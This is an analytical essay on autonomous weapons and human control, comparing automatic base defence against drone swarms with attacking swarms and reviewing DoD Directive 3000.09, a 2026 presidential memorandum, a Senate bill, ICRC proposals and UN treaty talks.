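Suppose a medical helicopter returns during the raid, flying low at 50 m/s with a broken transponder and without having contacted the tower. It would meet the target criteria for location, altitude, speed and transponder code. Its size should stop the system from firing automatically, because both the radar and the camera can tell a helicopter from a small drone, and the decision would then go to a person. A friendly drone returning with the same fault would meet every criterion unless it matched a planned flight. The rules would probably cause some friendly drones to be shot down, but they protect aircraft with people on board much better.

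A base in the United States has less control over the air around it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet C-UAS Policy in the US Homeland* gave base commanders 60 days in early 2026 to write their own counter-drone procedures. Unmanned Airspace reported that the new policy lets commanders act beyond the base's fence and treats unauthorised surveillance of a designated site as a threat. A hobbyist's camera drone might therefore count as one.

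On 9 February, border officials at Fort Bliss in Texas used a military laser against what they thought were drug cartel drones, according to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*. The aviation authorities then briefly closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport. The incident suggests that keeping a zone clear next to a civilian airport would be hard, though it isn't evidence about automatic firing, because people operated the laser.

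### Is control in advance enough?

The main argument for relying on these advance controls is that people judge better when they are not under attack. A commander writing the rules beforehand can look at flight plans, ask a lawyer and test the rules in a simulator, none of which an operator can do in 24 seconds during an attack.

Work thinks that a person who has deliberately ordered a lawful attack does not need to supervise each later step. His example is an American bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles. Each munition picks its own target within seconds, so supervising them individually would take 40 operators.

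In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, objects that "in the loop" describes a person's place in the process but not what they contribute. The term covers both an operator who understands the situation and one who presses a button whenever a light comes on. DiNapoli would call control meaningful if a person can understand and shape what the system does. People can do this when they design and test the system, operate it and supervise it, and less control at one stage requires more at another.

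By this standard, the airbase commander has a good deal of control without approving any shot. Three of the four earlier definitions that DiNapoli compares also require an ability to intervene. People at the airbase have that ability for most targets, but not for two drones that appear together at 1.5 km. DiNapoli rejects the requirement as too narrow and inconsistent with what armed forces already do.

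The argument is weaker when it relies on design alone. DiNapoli endorses the view that the programmers of C-RAM, a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, in effect make the targeting decision even when the gun fires by itself. But programmers who decide how a mortar round should look on radar can't know whether a helicopter will be landing on the night the gun is used.

DiNapoli also compares supervising a swarm to microwaving popcorn, where the cook can't control each kernel but can stop the oven if the popcorn starts to burn. This kind of control may not prevent the first mistake, so it is good enough when that mistake would waste an interceptor but not when it would kill a crew.

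The ICRC argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that to control a weapon in advance, users must judge every strike it could make across the whole area and period of use, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. It considers this possible only under strict limits. For example, users might be able to make that judgement for a 5 km zone over ten minutes, but they could not make it for a whole province over a week.

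Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* goes further, saying that earlier human input "cannot substitute" for control during use. It suggests that some systems may have to work at human speed. The airbase can't slow the drones down, but a radar further out can give it more time.

A veto gives people no control if they don't have time to use it. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that a reviewer who can only rubber-stamp the machine's choices adds delay without adding safety. It recommends either slowing or narrowing the system until review is possible, or admitting that the machine is deciding and designing the safeguards for that. Sending three doubtful tracks to the operator follows the first approach and letting the gun fire alone at close range follows the second, but showing the operator 40 countdowns would do neither.

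After months of uneventful shifts, operators may trust the system too readily to veto its mistakes, even when they could. To counter this automation bias, Cowen and Williams recommend regular practice with critical events, and displays that show the steps behind a decision and make the operator question them.

For missiles and drones in a small zone, setting limits on firing in advance seems to give people enough control if the commander can keep friendly aircraft out and quickly change the permission to fire when that fails. The greatest danger is that someone outside the battery knows about a returning aircraft but the system has no record of it, so a reliable line to the control tower may prevent more mistakes than a button for vetoing shots.

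### Why a swarm sent to attack is different

Most of the reasons for defending a base automatically don't apply to sending out a swarm that finds and attacks targets by itself, especially when the targets are people. Supporters of autonomy sometimes move from arguing for the first to arguing for the second.

The attacker can often wait, while the base has 100 seconds to respond to an incoming drone. A drone that can fly for 30 minutes loses only 7% of that time if it circles for two minutes while a person checks the target. DiNapoli imagines an autonomous Reaper drone following enemy fighters down a street with civilians nearby. It fires as soon as the law allows and kills several civilians. If it had waited one more block, it might have killed none. A person might have chosen to wait, although no rule required it.

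Commanders can also create time pressure when no incoming missile requires it. The article in The Cipher Brief cites reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israeli operators in Gaza were made to work too fast to properly check the targets they approved from an AI system called Lavender.

Some targets, such as mobile missile launchers, do disappear quickly. In the 1990s the United States began developing LOCAAS, a small weapon that would search for them. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) and attack anything that matched its library of targets. Tests succeeded, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, according to Work. The search area was only twice the size of the 5 km zone around the airbase, but a commander can close the sky over a base, whereas the launchers would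 be hiding on enemy territory where other people live and drive.

People are also much harder to identify as targets than drones. If a small object is flying straight at a base at night, defenders already have strong evidence of what it is, but they have no such evidence about a person walking along a road. The ICRC points out that whether someone may be attacked can change before the strike, for example because they are wounded or surrendering. A radar can pick out "small drones below 300 metres" but not "enemy fighters who haven't surrendered". Advance permission to attack people would therefore leave the hardest judgement to the machine.

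The ICRC adds that users may be able to predict a complex swarm's behaviour only as probabilities. It thinks such swarms would probably be unlawful if they relied on machine learning, because a commander couldn't reasonably foresee their effects. The ICRC campaigns for new limits on these weapons, and better testing might make some swarms more predictable. But a commander who can't roughly predict what a swarm will do has little basis for authorising its use.

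Some autonomous attacks are closer to automatic defence than to an attacking swarm. CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979, lay on the deep seabed and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It did not target surface ships, there were no civilians at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. A defence that automatically fires back at the people who launched the drones, however, has many of the problems of an attacking swarm. The important questions are who or what the weapon can hit, whether anyone else could be there, and whether there is time for a person to approve the shot.

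Holding fire after losing contact with a commander is also more dangerous for the airbase than for an attacking swarm. Incoming drones may kill people on the base, while an attacking swarm usually just misses a chance to attack and its drones can fly home.

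## What do current rules allow?

Neither American policy nor international law requires a person to approve every shot. The main American policy, Directive 3000.09, has since 2012 allowed supervised systems to fire by themselves at incoming missiles and drones. It restricts swarms that choose their own targets more tightly, but doesn't ban them.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" has no official definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that in 2016 American diplomats described the phrase as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the situation. Either an operator who approves each shot or a commander who wrote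 careful firing rules a few hours earlier could meet the standard.

The Department of Defense directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, which roughly means a human in the loop. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but its operators can step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which means a human is on the loop. The directive also covers autonomous weapons that nobody supervises.

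Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the three who decide on development. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended, that its design accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

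Little is known about how strict this review is in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed to go through it. By early 2023 the Pentagon was declining to discuss specific weapons. Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the policy, said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini said that policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point, which was stricter than the directive then in force. The directive required special approval for an unsupervised lethal weapon, but it allowed a supervised system to defend a base without a person approving each shot. Pelini's office may have had narrower rules of its own.

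### The exceptions for defence

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, and neither do autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers. The most relevant exceptions are for operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles. The table compares these with the exceptions in the previous version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

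| What the system defends | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bases with people on them | Exempt for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks" | The same, and the weapon can be somewhere else on a network |
| Ships, aircraft and vehicles with people on board | Exempt for the same attacks, if the weapon is on board | The same, and the weapon can be elsewhere on a network |
| Unmanned vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt once they are deployed on operations |
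| Permitted targets | Anything except people | "Materiel", meaning equipment |

The terms "time-critical" and "saturation" closely match the problems of delay and numbers. The Pentagon therefore accepted the core of the argument about human speed more than a decade ago, at least for defence.

But the exceptions don't follow General Murray's distinction between shooting at a machine and shooting at a person. A crewed jet is also materiel, so a supervised gun can be exempt even if its target has a pilot. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher at George Mason University, made the same point about enemy tanks to Breaking Defense.

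Kallenborn was more concerned about the exception for unmanned vehicles, where "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". His example was a robot dog that carries supplies and has an automatic cannon to protect itself. If it wanders near enemy tanks, it could fight them even though nobody sent its design to the senior officials. The wording supports his concern, because this exception omits the requirement that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack. But an operator still has to supervise the cannon, and the law of war applies.

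Breaking Defense also inferred from the new wording on networks that a weapon may keep firing if its link to a distant supervisor fails, but the text doesn't settle the question. The exception applies only to operator-supervised systems, and it is hard to see how an operator could step in without a link. However, the definition concerns how engineers designed the system, so a weapon built to let an operator stop it might still qualify after its link fails.

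The Pentagon played down the changes in a department news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, where Garamone (2023) wrote that the core of the directive was unchanged. The general standard on human judgement did stay the same, but the exceptions became noticeably wider.

The 2023 revision also dropped the Pentagon's 2012 requirement that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle not start choosing new targets if it loses contact. The current definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect, but the explicit rule was clearer.

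A weapon that skips the senior review still has to pass tests and a legal review, and its operators need training and a clear way to switch it off. The directive also requires AI in weapons to comply with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. But Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledged that AI weapons and other projects don't always follow the guidelines closely.

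### A base, a missile and a swarm

An airbase under attack from 40 drones fits the exception well. It has people on it, the drones are equipment, and the attack is urgent and large. Its defence system can fire without approval if an operator is watching and can stop the firing before the damage becomes unacceptable.

That condition doesn't guarantee a chance to veto the first shot, so the commander can much more credibly claim to supervise a fast gun if friendly aircraft are staying out of its way. In Michael's example of a base where everyone is asleep, someone would have to be awake. The exception would not cover a system that automatically struck the people who launched the drones.

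A warship or Patriot battery that intercepts a hypersonic missile near the end of its flight also fits, provided it is protecting a crewed ship or base. The space-based interceptors planned for Golden Dome would hit a rocket as it climbs, perhaps 10,000 km from anything they are protecting, which is hard to describe as "local defense" of an installation. They would probably need the senior review if they selected targets by themselves. If an officer approved firing at a particular missile, the weapon would be semi-autonomous and wouldn't need the review.

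An attacking swarm could be semi-autonomous or autonomous under the directive, depending on what its operator sends it to attack. Suppose a brigade's drones have spotted a formation of enemy tanks. If an operator sends a swarm to destroy that formation, the swarm is semi-autonomous, because the directive lists a "particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group. If the operator sends it to destroy any tanks it can find, it is an autonomous weapon system and needs the review, because a type of tank isn't a specific group.

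Just Security describes a case in which the first swarm arrives 20 minutes later and the tanks have scattered. At 30 km/h, each tank could be 10 km away in any direction, so the swarm might have to search more than 300 square kilometres. A tank it finds there might not belong to the original formation. The group the operator selected no longer exists, and the directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may continue. The safest option is to make the swarm request approval again, which requires a working link to the operator.

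A weapon's settings matter as well as its hardware. Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that an operator still makes the final decision to engage. The directive partly addresses this by requiring review of any weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they are not intended to work autonomously in any mode, and that intention could change quickly with a software update.

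No American exception covers a swarm that selects people as targets, so the three senior officials would have to review such a weapon under the directive, and they could approve it. According to Just Security, there are no reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack, but the Pentagon hasn't directly denied doing so.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, also requires a review every year. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

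The memorandum leaves open how much human control the new version should require. It tells the national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also to ensure their AI is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", a standard that a human on the loop would meet. It does not require the Pentagon to keep or drop the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

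Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, objected a week later. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards or hurried reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident in an allied country, to make the ally restrict American use of its bases or airspace. Gallego asked for answers to six questions by 26 June, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory.

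Gallego's warning about manipulation is plausible. In 2003, accidental radar interference created a false missile track that led a Patriot system to kill a US Navy pilot, and an enemy could try to create one on purpose. But he was objecting to a rewrite that nobody had drafted yet, and a rewrite could also make things safer, for example by explaining what a swarm should do when its target group scatters.

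No revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version remains the best guide. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new policy may be secret.

### What Congress has proposed

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, whereas it would need Congress to change a law. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the directive into the annual defence bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee's text would write the existing review process into law and require commanders and operators to have "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It also sets several practical requirements:

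- Operators must be able to supervise the weapon and to intervene or end an engagement.
- The weapon must have a fail-safe that allows manual control.
- It must record which targets it selected and the logic behind each choice.
- The Pentagon must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The text would also ban using AI and autonomy for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Otherwise, it generally supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

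O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, wrote that the provision would effectively override Trump's memorandum by preventing the Pentagon from eliminating human involvement. It may prevent complete elimination, but the directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot, so writing it into law wouldn't either. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also found that the bill doesn't spell out what human judgement would look like. The committee specified the controls a weapon needs, but not how much thought a person has to give to using them.

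These requirements would change little for defending a base or ship, because the exempt systems already need a supervisor. They could matter much more for an attacking swarm. If operators must always be able to intervene, it would be hard to justify sending armed drones where their links are likely to fail. The rule is much weaker if the weapon only has to include a way to intervene, which may not work at a given moment.

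The repository could be the most useful part. There is no good public record of how often operators catch an automatic system's mistake in time. A count of near misses would help measure this, if Congress or outside researchers could see it.

The committee voted 18 to 9 in June to send the bill to the full Senate. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but would leave it more freedom. Congress does not appear to have passed a final bill by early December. Vincent reported that, as of 30 November, the officials setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command still planned to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of the year.

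### The November counter-drone guidance

Hegseth's latest instructions on stopping drones, dated 5 November 2026, are about a different kind of delay, in approving requests to use counter-drone equipment. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), officials must record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's work against drones. Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection.

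The memo described in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) is about how long it takes to buy counter-drone weapons and get approval to use them. In Vincent's account, it doesn't change who may give permission to fire or let a system fire without permission. The task force's spokesperson, quoted in the same article, was criticising the approval process rather than the weapons' operators when he or she complained in October about "a slow-moving bureaucracy".

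The new record could still affect decisions about firing, because officials now have to report a risk when they refuse a request but not when they approve one. This could encourage them to approve requests even where refusing is sensible, such as beside a busy civilian airport. Recording mistaken shots and near misses in the same place would give a fairer picture.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

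Michael used his drone and missile scenarios in contract talks with Anthropic, whose terms restricted military use of its AI model Claude. He told Pirate Wires that the company granted an exception for the laser defending a sleeping base. He said it answered the hypersonic barrage scenario with "maybe that's an exception", but said the Pentagon should call each time it needed one. He also said Anthropic was open to his argument that space-based defences need automation.

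Anthropic called Michael's characterisation "patently false", according to a Semafor report that Pirate Wires cites. Michael answered that 20 people in the room could confirm his account. Without a record of the meeting, we cannot tell who is right. If Anthropic did propose a telephone call for each new case, that was a poor way to handle a missile 90 seconds away, though the two sides could have agreed on such cases beforehand.

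Even by Michael's account, Anthropic didn't object in principle to automatic defence in either scenario. But Michael wanted permission for all lawful uses, because he couldn't predict every exception that a department of three million people might need. Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. It argued that its technology wasn't yet reliable enough for such weapons. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

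Permission for "all lawful uses" is broad because the law doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. But a military can't easily make plans if its supplier decides case by case which uses to allow. The dispute is weak evidence about whether people are too slow, since Phalanx and Patriot could fire automatically decades before Claude existed.

### The law of armed conflict

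International law has no rule about humans in, on or out of the loop. It regulates what people may attack and how much care they must take. The three rules that matter most here are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which applies them to violence in defence as well as in attack. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts the basic principles.

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives, never civilians. An incoming missile or armed drone is plainly a military objective, so the legal danger in air defence is mistaking something else for a missile or armed drone. Distinction is much harder for a swarm searching for targets on the ground. A tank is a military objective, but a pickup truck may not be, and fighters may not be attacked once they surrender.

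Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. In air defence, that harm comes mostly from falling debris and interceptors that miss. Suppose a drone is flying over a village at 50 m/s towards an ammunition depot, with a kilometre of empty fields between the village and the depot. Once the drone has left the village, the defenders have 20 seconds to shoot it down over the fields. Software could follow a rule to wait until then if someone had marked the village on its map. The calculation is different if the drone is about to hit a block of flats, because letting it through would probably kill more people than the debris.

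The person who launches a swarm over 300 square kilometres has to make this judgement without knowing where the strikes will happen. One tank might be in a forest and another beside a school. The swarm's software can estimate how many people are nearby, but under the law, the people who plan and decide on the attack must weigh those lives against the military advantage.

The rule on precautions is the most directly relevant to speed. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and must cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available. A crew with 17 seconds doesn't have to make all the checks that a crew with two minutes could.

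But the duty also applies to those who plan the defence, who often have days to prepare. When an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020, Iran had left its airspace open to airliners while its air defences were on alert for cruise missiles. Closing the airspace would have protected the passengers without shortening the operator's time to decide. A short decision window therefore excuses less than it seems to, because planners can take much of the care the law requires before the attack.

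Skipping checks is harder to justify for an attacking swarm, since it can usually wait. A commander who learns that the tanks have left and refugees have arrived must also cancel the attack, which isn't possible if the swarm is out of contact. Just Security adds that it is unclear whether, or how, the commander would be responsible if the swarm then broke the law while chasing scattered tanks.

### The limits the ICRC wants

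The ICRC has argued since 2021 that these rules need to be more specific. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes requiring human supervision and limiting the targets, the situations of use, and the area, duration and scale of use. The table applies these proposals to the three cases.

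| ICRC proposal | Base against drones | Interception of a hypersonic missile | Attacking swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban unpredictable weapons | Simple firing rules should pass | Should pass | Doubtful, especially with machine learning |
| Ban targeting people | Passes | Passes | Fails if sent against people |
| Attack only objects that are military by nature | Attack drones pass, a hobbyist's drone doesn't | Passes near the target, but a climbing rocket could be a space launch | Tanks pass, ordinary trucks don't |
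| Limit area, duration and scale | Easy | Easy for one battery, hard for a worldwide shield | Hard if the swarm has to search widely |
| Use only where there are no civilians | Requires clear airspace | Usually passes at high altitude | Rarely passes near towns and roads |
| Keep effective human supervision | Passes if someone is on watch and has time to act | May be too late for the first shot | Fails if the link is lost |

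An automatic defence could therefore satisfy most of these proposals without a person approving each shot, although timely supervision would be difficult with the fastest guns. Few swarms could satisfy the proposals, but an attacking weapon could if its targets were distinctive enough and far from civilians. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, has been able to find and attack enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, according to Just Security.

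An enemy could exploit the proposals' ban on autonomous attacks near civilians by putting its launchers in a town. The existing rules already create a similar incentive, though, and a person could still approve a strike there if it was lawful.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2013, mostly in a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026. But in the summer of 2026 Just Security wrote that the talks had made only modest progress, partly because states disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

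They can also disagree about whether a particular weapon was autonomous. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya that engaged retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones chose their own targets, but the manufacturer says a person carries out the strikes. A treaty would need a way to settle such cases, perhaps by requiring weapons to keep records like those in the Senate bill.

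The main positions are as follows.

| State or group | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Existing law is enough, and voluntary principles are better than a treaty |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and talks should stay within the convention |
| China | Supports a ban in principle, but only on a narrowly defined group of weapons |
| States that want a treaty, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico | Ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others |

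China's position is further from a treaty than it sounds, because it defines unacceptable weapons narrowly. A weapon must be lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once activated, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that people don't expect, a combination few armed forces would want. A swarm with a working stop command wouldn't meet that definition, even if it chose all its own targets.

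In September 2025, 42 states made a joint statement to the expert group in favour of "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Australia was not among them. The phrase is as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it sounds stricter. British defence policy also uses the phrase, to mean human involvement that suits the context, which is close to the American idea.

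The convention works by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block a treaty there. In late 2025, both voted against a General Assembly resolution on the subject that more than 150 states supported. Those states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did with landmines in the 1990s. It would come sooner, but it wouldn't bind countries that stayed out, probably including those with the most advanced weapons.

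The expert group was due to report on elements of a possible agreement at the convention's review conference in November 2026, when its mandate ended. Even a new protocol adopted there could take effect only six months after 20 states had accepted it, so no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force in early December.

A treaty like the one the ICRC proposes would leave most automatic missile and drone defences legal. Governments that oppose it would therefore have to justify the weapons it would prohibit, including swarms that choose which people to attack, rather than rely mainly on the example of a missile seconds from a ship.
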